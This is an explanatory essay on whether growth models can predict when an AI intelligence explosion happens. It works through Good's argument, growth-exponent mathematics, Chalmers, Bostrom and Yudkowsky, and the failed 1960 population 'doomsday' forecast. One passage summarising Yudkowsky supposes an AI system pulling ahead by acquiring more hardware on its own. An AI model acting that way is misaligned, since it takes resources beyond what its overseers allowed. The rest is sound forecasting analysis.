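# Whether exponential growth models can predict the timing of an AI-driven intelligence explosion

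## What would it mean to predict when an intelligence explosion will happen?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems that improve AI compress years of progress into months or less. People have discussed the idea since the 1960s, mostly without numbers, but forecasters have recently begun to predict when it will happen. Some fit a growth curve to measurements of AI progress and extend it. Others write equations that treat AI research as a feedback loop, in which the output of research speeds up further research, and solve for when growth becomes explosive. Both methods can produce a specific year, and sometimes a month.

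### Good's argument and the loop behind it

The British statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

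The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument needs the design step to repeat: the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than the one before. But repetition alone does not produce an explosion. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points to some score of ability, the second adds five, the third two and a half, and so on, each gain half the one before. The machines would keep improving forever but never gain more than twenty points in total. And if each redesign took ten years, even large gains might look like ordinary progress. Good's argument doesn't specify how large the gains are or how long each redesign takes, so no date follows from it. Good nevertheless predicted that someone would, more probably than not, build such a machine within the twentieth century, in a passage that the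 novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

The loop is now called recursive self-improvement, but writers disagree about what the term covers. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two researchers found that some authors apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth that needs no humans at all. Ord uses the term for the loop in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, whatever share of the work humans still do. His usage is the most inclusive and probably the most convenient. In that sense recursive self-improvement has already begun, and the dispute is about how strong it will get.

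The loop can run through hardware, software or both. Hardware improves slowly because better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a developer can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists. Much of the recent debate therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration driven by better algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this is plausible once AI systems can fully automate AI research and development.

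### The warning of September 2026

The question has since become mainstream in the field. On 28 September 2026, Chan, Winter and twenty co-authors published a warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

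Chan and colleagues claim that AI systems are on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, and that this could set off a software intelligence explosion. In their account, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces even better systems, and the cycle repeats.

They estimate the size of that workforce from OpenAI's computing power, which alone could generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of twenty million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. They allow that this estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that an AI system as good as an expert researcher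 would need no more computing power to run than today's systems do, which could easily be wrong.

The authors qualify their claim. They call the evidence "preliminary" and sometimes mixed, and they name four frictions: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as long training runs. They think the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, but say that it rests on limited data and stylised assumptions. They find evidence pointing both ways on computing power and have no direct evidence on slow processes. They also judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion would need.

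They also give no calendar date for an intelligence explosion. They come closest with a "tentative" extrapolation in which AI systems can carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, and a conditional calculation in which a year's progress takes about five weeks some time after full automation. So the paper is good evidence that well-placed people take the possibility seriously, but much weaker evidence about timing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from January 2026, also describes disagreement over today's research tools, in which some observers see the early stages of Good's loop and others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

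### Exponential growth and faster kinds

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage over equal periods. Its doubling time, the time it would take to double at its current growth rate, is then constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2 after one year, 4 after two and 1,024 after ten. The amount added each year rises from 1 in the first year to 512 in the tenth, but the growth rate stays at 100 per cent a year.

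The resources behind AI have grown in roughly this way. Forecasters often track them as effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), multiplies three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending on hardware and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10 and describes as conservative. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute doubles about every 3.6 months and would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade.

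Even that would not be an explosion in the sense defined above. If a year of progress means a fixed number of doublings, a year of progress on an exponential curve always takes a year. For years of progress to happen in months, the doubling time has to shrink.

Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is super-exponential. Some super-exponential growth is also singular, meaning that the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date if the pattern of growth continued. Ord stresses that the two are different, and the difference is clear from doubling times. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time stays constant, a billionfold rise, or about thirty doublings, takes about thirty years. If the doublings instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the same rise takes about four years. Those times still add up without limit, so the quantity is finite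 on every future date. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, starting from a year, the doubling times never add up to more than two years. The billionfold rise and any larger one then take just under two years, and the quantity would reach infinity at the two-year mark.

Hardly anyone expects the modelled quantity to actually become infinite. Ord is unsure whether anyone working on these models does, and modellers expect the growth law to fail before that point. The word "singularity" adds to the confusion because, as Genewein and colleagues note, people commonly use it for any rapid take-off, including growth that has no mathematical singularity.

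### The four ingredients of a date

Predicting the date of an intelligence explosion requires a quantity to track, a law for how it grows, values for the law's parameters, and an event that counts as the explosion.

Candidates for the quantity include effective compute, software efficiency and scores on tests of ability. Choosing one is hard because software can improve by doing the same work more efficiently or by doing work that was impossible before. Chan and colleagues write that it is "frustratingly" unclear how a single number should weigh these two kinds of improvement. Ord adds that a model of efficiency alone describes growth in the quantity of AI labour, so it is not strictly a model of intelligence.

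The law may come from past data or from a theory of how research works. Several laws will often fit data from a short period about equally well, but their predictions can diverge soon afterwards. The parameters are the numbers the law leaves unspecified, such as the starting level, the current growth rate and, in models of the research loop, how fast returns diminish. Errors in these parameters compound. Genewein and colleagues warn that under exponential or faster growth, uncertainty grows so quickly that a median forecast may be of little use for decisions.

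The event has probably received the least attention of the four. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is "tricky", and leave this to future work.

### One curve, several dates

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) reviewed the literature since Good and found that most of the terms appeared only in the publication that coined them. Forecasts similarly differ in what they predict.

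Writers on the intelligence explosion describe different events. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026) considers AI research done without humans, by a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He gives this at least a 60 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2028. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) report a mathematical singularity within six years in one simple simulation. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines the event as crossing a threshold beyond which improvement amplifies itself, however intelligent the systems are by then.

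A hypothetical growth curve shows how much this matters. Suppose software efficiency is 1 on 1 January 2027, and the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed from then on. The first doubling takes twelve months, and each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. Suppose also that AI systems can do all AI research once efficiency reaches 8.

| Event that counts as the explosion | Date on the invented curve |
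|---|---|
| Improvement amplifies itself, with outside inputs fixed | January 2027 |
| AI systems can do all AI research | June 2029 |
| Progress runs ten times as fast as at the start (a year's worth in about five weeks) | July 2031 |
| Ten years' progress at the starting pace has fitted into one year | November 2031 |
| Mathematical singularity | January 2032 |

The dates span five years, although the course of progress is the same in every row. Two forecasters could agree on all the data and equations and still publish dates several years apart. They could also publish the same date while expecting quite different things.

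If the curve is instead an exponential that doubles every twelve months, full automation arrives in January 2030, and the other rows are empty because the percentage growth rate never rises. A forecaster can use a steady exponential to estimate when a level will be crossed, but predicting an explosion requires a separate assumption that crossing that level changes the law of growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) disputes this step. It uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for the stronger condition, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. Some writers have treated full automation as sufficient for this, but whether it is depends on how strongly each improvement feeds into the next.

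### Whether, when and how far

Whether progress will accelerate and when it will do so depend on different numbers. On the invented curve, each doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the last, and any figure below 100 would also mean acceleration. The length of the first doubling, twelve months, affects only the timing. If it were twenty-four months, the singularity would move from 2032 to 2037, but growth would be just as super-exponential. A researcher could therefore establish that AI progress will accelerate without being able to say in which decade.

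A third question is how far the acceleration goes. Chan and colleagues accept that returns to research must eventually fall too low to sustain it, because computation has physical limits, but they do not know how much progress is possible before then. Ord lists several lower limits that could stop growth sooner, including those of silicon chips and neural networks, gaps in the training data, and flaws in the system that started the process. If the invented curve has room for only six doublings, full automation still comes in June 2029, but progress peaks in September 2030 at a little under four times its starting pace, and the last three events in the table never happen. People would disagree about whether that was an intelligence explosion.

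Researchers know more about some of these questions than others. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, concluded in 2026 that rapid movement towards fully automated AI research has empirical support, but that how much acceleration would follow is less well understood. The researchers writing for METR consider several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. That conclusion is about whether an acceleration will happen and how far it will go, and it is compatible with almost any date.

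## Why does exponential growth depend on constant returns to reinvestment?

The growth law, one of the four ingredients of a predicted date, determines whether a curve contains an explosion. The simplest law in use has one adjustable exponent, and growth is exponential only when that exponent is exactly 1.

Compound interest shows why exponential growth depends on constant returns to reinvestment. At 5 per cent, an account holding £100 earns £5 in a year and one holding £200 earns £10. Doubling the balance doubles the interest, so the balance grows by the same percentage however large it gets. Returns to reinvestment are constant when each doubling of the reinvested stock doubles the amount added to it per unit of time. Percentage growth would slow as the balance grew if the bank paid a lower rate on larger balances, and speed up if it paid a higher one.

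### One equation and three kinds of growth

Let A be the stock that feeds back into its own growth, such as the efficiency of AI software. The law is

dA/dt = kA^p

where dA/dt is the amount added per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the overall speed, and p is the growth exponent. Doubling A multiplies the amount added by 2^p, which is exactly 2 when p is 1, about 1.74 when p is 0.8 and about 2.30 when p is 1.2. The equation describes a closed loop, in which outside inputs such as chips and human researchers stay fixed.

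To solve it, put everything involving A on one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from the start, when A equals A₀, to a later time t. If p is 1, the result is ln(A/A₀) = kt, so

A = A₀e^(kt)

which is exponential growth at the constant rate k. For any other p, the result is

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt

It helps to replace k with something a forecaster can observe. The growth rate at the start is g = kA₀^(p−1), and dividing the whole equation by A₀^(1−p) then gives

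A = A₀ × [1 + (1 − p)gt]^(1/(1−p))

When p is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A rises as a power of time. With p at 0.5 that power is 2, and with p at 0.8 it is 5. Growth of this kind never stops, but its percentage rate falls towards zero. When p is above 1, the term (1 − p) is negative, so the bracket shrinks, and the power outside it is negative too. A therefore goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero, at

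t* = 1/((p − 1)g)

Suppose A starts at 1 and its initial growth rate, if sustained, would double it every year, so g is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693.

| | p = 0.8 | p = 1.0 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A after one year | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| A after five years | 14 | 32 | 368 |
| A after seven years | 30 | 128 | 44 million |
| Time for A to reach 1,000 | 21.5 years | 10.0 years | 5.4 years |
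| Singularity | none | none | 7.2 years |

After one year the three curves are within about 10 per cent of each other, so a noisy measurement might not be enough to tell them apart. After five years the highest is about 26 times the lowest.

Under this law, the doubling time changes at a constant rate. If it starts at twelve months, it stays there when p is 1, lengthens by about 1.7 months every year when p is 0.8, and shortens by about 1.7 months every year when p is 1.2, reaching zero after 7.2 years. The invented curve used earlier to compare definitions, on which each doubling took 80 per cent as long as the one before, follows the same law with p at about 1.32.

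### An exponential has no special date

An exponential curve has the same shape from every starting point. Measuring from year 20, with that year's level set to 1, gives the same curve as measuring from year 0 with that year's level set to 1. The curve therefore has no point at which growth takes off. A graph on a linear scale always seems to show one, but the apparent bend moves whenever the axes change.

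In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gave the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially but never produces a "wealth explosion", and the same is true at a higher rate. His other example was computing power, which grew by about 60 per cent a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in all, while its effects on society arrived gradually.

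People disagree about whether to call exponential growth an explosion, partly because "accelerating" has two meanings. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added each year, from relative growth, the percentage added. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. It can also be slow. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) instead treats exponential growth as the intelligence explosion itself. The definition used here is closer to Thorstad's stricter usage.

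An exponential model can therefore predict only when A will cross a threshold that the forecaster has chosen. In the example, A reaches 1,000 after 10.0 years. If the threshold that matters is 10,000, the date moves to 13.3 years, and the model gives no basis for choosing between the two. When p is 1.2, the same change moves the date only from 5.4 years to 6.1, because nearly all the growth happens just before the singularity. The date then depends much more on the exponent than on the threshold. If p is 1.1 instead of 1.2, the singularity moves from 7.2 years to 14.4.

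A forecaster who wants to date the explosion itself can either argue that p is already above 1 or start with an exponential and assume that something breaks the trend. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, describes a well-known break of this kind, the "speed explosion". Computer speed doubles every two years while humans design the processors. Once human-level AI systems take over the design work, faster processors also make the designers faster, so the next doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on. Speed would become infinite four years after the handover. At the handover p rises from 1 to 2, because A now raises both the size of each improvement and the pace of the work. The model doesn't predict when the handover happens, so the forecaster has to get that date from somewhere else and add four years.

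The break could also be a jump in k with p still at 1, which would move progress from one exponential to a steeper one. If the doubling time fell from a year to a month, a year of progress at the old pace would take a month, which meets the definition of an intelligence explosion without a singularity. Again, the date of the explosion is the assumed date of the jump.

### The knife edge

Ord explains that economists call p = 1 a knife edge because growth is exponential only at that value. If p is 0.99, the percentage growth rate eventually falls toward zero, while if p is 1.01, it rises without limit and the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. If p could be any number in some range, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to equal exactly 1.

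Small departures from constant returns make a large difference only over long periods. In the example with yearly doubling, ten years of growth multiply A by about 814 when p is 0.99, by 1,024 when p is 1 and by 1,317 when p is 1.01, and the singularity in the last case is 144 years away. A forecaster who cares about the next decade can therefore use an exponential without believing that returns are exactly constant. The need for exactly constant returns is a problem for anyone who expects exponential growth to continue through many more doublings, or who treats it as the default from which other growth laws depart.

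Ord points out that calling p = 1 vanishingly unlikely assumes that growth is proportional to some power of A, and that other laws, such as growth proportional to A times its logarithm, behave differently near the boundary at p = 1.

Exponential trends are common in technology, even though constant returns are a special case, because many of these trends come from loops that are not closed. Ord describes a standard model by the economist Charles Jones in which ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers could not sustain exponential progress. Technology still grows exponentially in that model because the number of researchers does.

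A straight line on a logarithmic chart is weak evidence of constant returns, because growing outside effort can produce the same line. Suppose p is 0.5, well below constant returns, but outside effort doubles every two years and multiplies the amount added. Growth then settles at one doubling a year, and the curve looks the same as one with p at 1. If the outside effort stopped growing, however, A would increase about 20-fold over the next ten years instead of 1,024-fold. To estimate p, a researcher has to separate what the stock contributes to its own growth from what people add from outside.

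Some sceptics doubt that an exponent above 1 is realistic. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, Felten sees no theoretical basis for a literal singularity and argues that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially. Human population is at least a partial exception. Ord recounts that the economist Michael Kremer found that, over a million years, the population growth rate was roughly proportional to population itself, which corresponds to p of about 2. But that pattern didn't last, and Thorstad cites United Nations projections in which the population levels off at around 11 billion. An exponent can stay above 1 for a very long time and then fall, and the fall would be hard to predict from earlier measurements.

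### Proportional gains from one generation to the next

Writers on the intelligence explosion were arguing about constant returns before most of them expressed the idea as an exponent. The philosopher Chalmers tried to make Good's argument rigorous and found that it rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, a system 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself.

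When the thesis holds, intelligence grows by a constant percentage per generation. At about 10%, it passes a hundred times its starting level in the forty-ninth generation, which would take 49 years if each generation takes a year, or about four years if each takes a month. The thesis alone can't give a date because it doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If every generation takes the same time, the thesis is equivalent to p = 1.

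Chalmers considered diminishing returns to be perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In his example, each percentage gain is half the one before, which caps the total improvement. He expected better returns than this because small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. He compared Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important.

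The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't establish proportionality. Nobody knows by what percentage Turing was the better designer, so we can't tell whether the results differed by a larger or smaller percentage. The example also covers only one step, while the argument depends on dozens in a row.

The thesis is meaningful only if it is meaningful to call one system "10 per cent more intelligent" than another. Suppose three successive systems score 100, 110 and 121 on some scale, so that each gain is 10 per cent. On the natural logarithm of that scale, the same systems score about 4.61, 4.70 and 4.80, and the percentage gains shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers accepted that any measure on which the argument works can almost certainly be rescaled into one on which it fails. Chess ratings involve the same choice of scale. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) notes that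 the usual Elo ratings and an exponentiated version make identical predictions about who will win, but progress that looks linear on the first looks exponential on the second.

Chalmers offered two remedies. The first is to allow only measures that match people's intuitions about intelligence, which seems too loose to fix an exponent. The second, which is more promising, is to replace intelligence with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, provided that it goes along with other abilities people care about. Programming speed has a natural unit, since a system that writes the same program in half the time is twice as fast. But a system that writes programs no earlier system could write has no obvious place on that scale.

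In a reply to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers said that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis and the structure of the space of possible minds, and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on these issues. One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, had objected that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had assumed a minimum gain in every generation. This assumption fixes the logical problem but doesn't show whether real systems would achieve that gain.

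Chalmers also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could teach people to be even better teachers, who could do the same for others, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this, probably because a teacher who becomes 10 per cent better doesn't obviously make their pupils 10 per cent better at teaching. AI design may be different, but the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so showing a difference requires evidence about returns.

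### Chain reactions and cognitive labour

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) frames the problem economically, in terms of "returns on cognitive reinvestment": how much additional thinking ability comes from using thinking ability to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds.

Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor, in 1942. Whether its reaction grew or died out depended on whether the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to, was above or below 1. The reactor ran at 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Yudkowsky notes that if the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same factor, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same multiplication factor can therefore produce growth at speeds more than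 a thousand times apart.

Yudkowsky sketches three scenarios. In the "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below 1 and exponentially more work produces only a linear gain, so w units of work return log(w). If w is a million, the return is about 13.8 units, and reinvesting those raises the next return by roughly 0.00001. In the "intelligence combustion", the factor is slightly above 1 and AI systems gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributes this view roughly to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double. In the "intelligence explosion", the factor is far above 1 and an AI system quickly pulls ahead by improving its own software or acquiring more hardware.

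The multiplication factor is easy to confuse with the growth exponent, p. In a reactor with a constant factor above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially, so p is 1 whether the factor is 1.0006 or 2.3. The factor determines whether there is growth at all, and p determines whether that growth slows or accelerates. Yudkowsky mixes the two in his second scenario when he infers a factor of about 1 from the world economy's exponential growth. That growth suggests that p is about 1, but it doesn't determine the factor, and it also depends on population and other inputs besides thinking.

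For the third scenario, Yudkowsky appeals to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in cognition apparently did not require exponentially more evolutionary effort. This counts against the fizzle. But he calls his own summary "incredibly oversimplified", and estimating an exponent from this evidence would require knowing how much more capable each species was than the last, which raises the problem of units again.

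Reinvestment makes sense here only if the return is in the same unit as the investment. The fizzle argument adds log(w) back to w, which assumes that both are amounts of cognitive work. That work could be measured in hours by a researcher of fixed ability. With constant returns, doubling the researcher-hours in use doubles the number of new ones added per month. Yudkowsky hoped that formal models of this kind could settle whether self-improvement would fizzle or take off, but he listed the timing of an intelligence explosion among the things that people probably cannot know.

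### Effort divided by difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closest to an equation in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists improvement). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, labels this step "true by definition". The equation therefore predicts nothing until someone specifies how effort and recalcitrance change as intelligence rises.

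Effort comes from the system itself and from outsiders. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which the system starts to contribute more than outsiders do. The guide's example of an organisation far from crossover is Google. If Google made its search 10 per cent faster, and its employees spent 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, it would save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. Well before crossover, most of the effort comes from outside, so the closed-loop equation is a poor description.

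After crossover, the system's effort is roughly proportional to its intelligence I, so recalcitrance determines the exponent p in dI/dt ∝ I^p. Ben Hoffman compares different recalcitrance curves in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, dI/dt is proportional to I² and there is a singularity. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the growth in effort and progress is linear. In general, if recalcitrance varies as I^q, then p = 1 − q.

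Bostrom's worked example uses falling recalcitrance. By Thorstad's account, intelligence in it doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Those figures follow if an outside team alone would double the system's intelligence every eighteen months, the system's own effort equals the team's at the start, and recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles. If recalcitrance is constant and the other assumptions stay the same, intelligence reaches three times its starting level after eighteen months and about 202 times after ten years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, those multiples are about 2.1 and 7.

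The evidence for falling recalcitrance is thin. Hoffman reports that Bostrom cites Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistor counts on chips, as an example of increasing returns. But chipmakers also kept increasing their research spending, so the steady doubling could hide rising difficulty, as in the example with p at 0.5. The guide records Bostrom expecting diminishing returns from drugs, genetic enhancement and, eventually, brain emulation, so Benthall overstates when he says that Bostrom never mentions the possibility that recalcitrance rises with intelligence. For AI, however, Bostrom thought it likely that recalcitrance would fall during the takeoff. The guide adds a step that his argument needs, that recalcitrance does not grow much between crossover and superintelligence, and its author was not persuaded that the argument holds.

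Benthall also observes that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. Hoffman's version assumes that intelligence and optimization power share a unit, which makes recalcitrance a length of time. Constant recalcitrance then means that a system would always need the same time to double its intelligence if it kept working at its current rate. This defines constant returns clearly, but it still requires a scale on which a system with twice the intelligence does twice the work.

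Counting AI labour provides such a scale. With the stock of chips fixed, a developer who doubles the efficiency of the software can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher, and so get twice the labour. Ord notes that economists modelling the loop now often measure efficiency for this reason. The drawback is that this measure doesn't capture improvements in intelligence itself.

Under constant returns, doubling the workforce doubles the absolute improvement in software efficiency, but the software is already twice as efficient, so the percentage rate of progress doesn't change. At p = 1.2, doubling the workforce raises that rate by about 15 per cent, and at p = 0.8 it lowers it by about 13 per cent. A researcher would need to detect a difference of that size to tell a singularity in 7.2 years from growth that gradually slows.

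## How did earlier growth models fare when they set dates?

Forecasters have put dates on explosive growth since at least 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has passed, and TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population in October 2026 at about 8.3 billion. Modellers of a software intelligence explosion now use the same kind of equation, with software in place of people, as Li, Gao and colleagues note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026).

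### Von Foerster's hyperbola

Standard population models made growth slow down as numbers rose, because animals compete for limited food. Von Foerster and his colleagues proposed that people are different because they can communicate. They can form coalitions until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition may be better at that game. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with population:

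dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

Here N is the number of people, and a and k are constants. This is the power law from the previous section with a growth exponent p of 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" used 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to copy one another. The best fit had k at 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes p about 2.01. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 per cent. With k so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before the predicted date. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next three doublings would take about 33, 17 and 8 years.

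The fitted value of t₀ was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, so the calculation supported a range from 2021 to 2032. That value falls in mid-November 2026, but the exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

Von Foerster probably didn't expect the prediction to come true. *Time* reported in 1960 that he was using the equation to warn of trouble ahead for any population growing at an accelerating rate. The complexity researcher Luis Rocha, in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), recalls discussing the paper with him and says von Foerster wanted to show how extrapolation fails in systems that regulate themselves. But he and his coauthors took the fit seriously. They had "considerable confidence" that technology would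 keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations, and wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years.

### How the population left the curve

The curve predicted population well for three decades, and if anything it was too low. The table compares it with current mid-year population estimates.

| Year | Von Foerster's curve | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
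| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8.1 billion |

Researchers kept checking the prediction, in articles such as "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987), both listed in the bibliography of Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that the population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, but that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve's accuracy began to falter around 1993. So a forecaster who tested the equation every few years would have found that it held up for about the first half of the forecast period.

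The population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. James's *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (2026) puts the present figure at about 2.2. Cohen writes that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children. Von Foerster and his co-authors thought such a mechanism would be extraordinarily hard to establish, and discussed legislation and heavy taxes on large families, but families in most of the world shrank without one.

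The growth law had to fail before 2026. Ten years before the singularity, the population would have needed to double in five years, and then again in two and a half, which is impossible for a species that takes well over a decade to reach adulthood. The singularity date was therefore only an upper limit on how long the law could last, and the law stopped working more than thirty years earlier.

### What a longer record shows

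Von Foerster and his colleagues also supported their date by arguing that, with the same form of equation and the evidence available in their times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If forecasts from such different periods converged on one date, that would be good evidence that growth had followed a single law throughout.

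The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that growth followed different laws in different periods. It was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, then mildly super-exponential until about 1700. After that, it followed the steep hyperbola that von Foerster had fitted to the whole period. The mildly super-exponential curve also has a singularity, but in the year 3130. A forecaster in 1700 with modern estimates of past populations could therefore have fitted thousands of years of data well and predicted a date eleven centuries later than von Foerster's. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which roughly quadrupled the speed of population growth at a given population size.

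Yakovenko's hyperbola, fitted to the data since 1700, reaches infinity in 2030, close to the original date, but the date is less certain than this agreement suggests. An earlier study by Johansen and Sornette, as Yakovenko describes it, used data up to 2000 and tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three gave decent fits, with k values of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, which correspond to growth exponents of about 2.14, 1.99 and 1.88. A change of less than 15 per cent in the exponent was therefore enough to move the date by twenty years.

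Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a smooth peak, also in 2030, at 8.23 billion people. The new curve fits the slowdown since 2000, but it may soon fail too. TechSpot's figure of 8.3 billion is already above the peak, although part of the gap could come from Yakovenko's use of World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the United Nations ones. The model also predicts that the population will fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, a drop of more than a quarter in 32 years. Yakovenko expects the hyperbola to break down because growth was becoming fast compared with a human lifetime, but that doesn't establish the shape of the curve afterwards.

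### Later dates, most of them still open

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge also said he would be surprised if such an intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He based these forecasts on the steady improvement of computer hardware and did not fit an equation. The first forecast is hard to score. No machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity by 2023, but someone could argue that the means of building one already existed. The second forecast remains open until the end of 2030.

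In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the computing power that a fixed sum of money could buy over the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators to microchips, and concluded that it was growing doubly exponentially. For example, a quantity that grows this way might double once in the first decade, twice in the second and four times in the third. Ord shows that A follows this pattern if its growth rate is proportional to A times its logarithm. This growth is faster than exponential, but A doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

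Kurzweil therefore had to set his dates by choosing thresholds on his curve. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) gives 2029 for machines that match human intelligence and 2045 for the singularity, which he defined roughly as the year when the machine intelligence created annually would be a billion times all the human intelligence of his day. A threshold of a million times would have given an earlier year on the same curve. Both predictions are still unresolved, and neither would be confirmed just because the price of computing stayed on trend.

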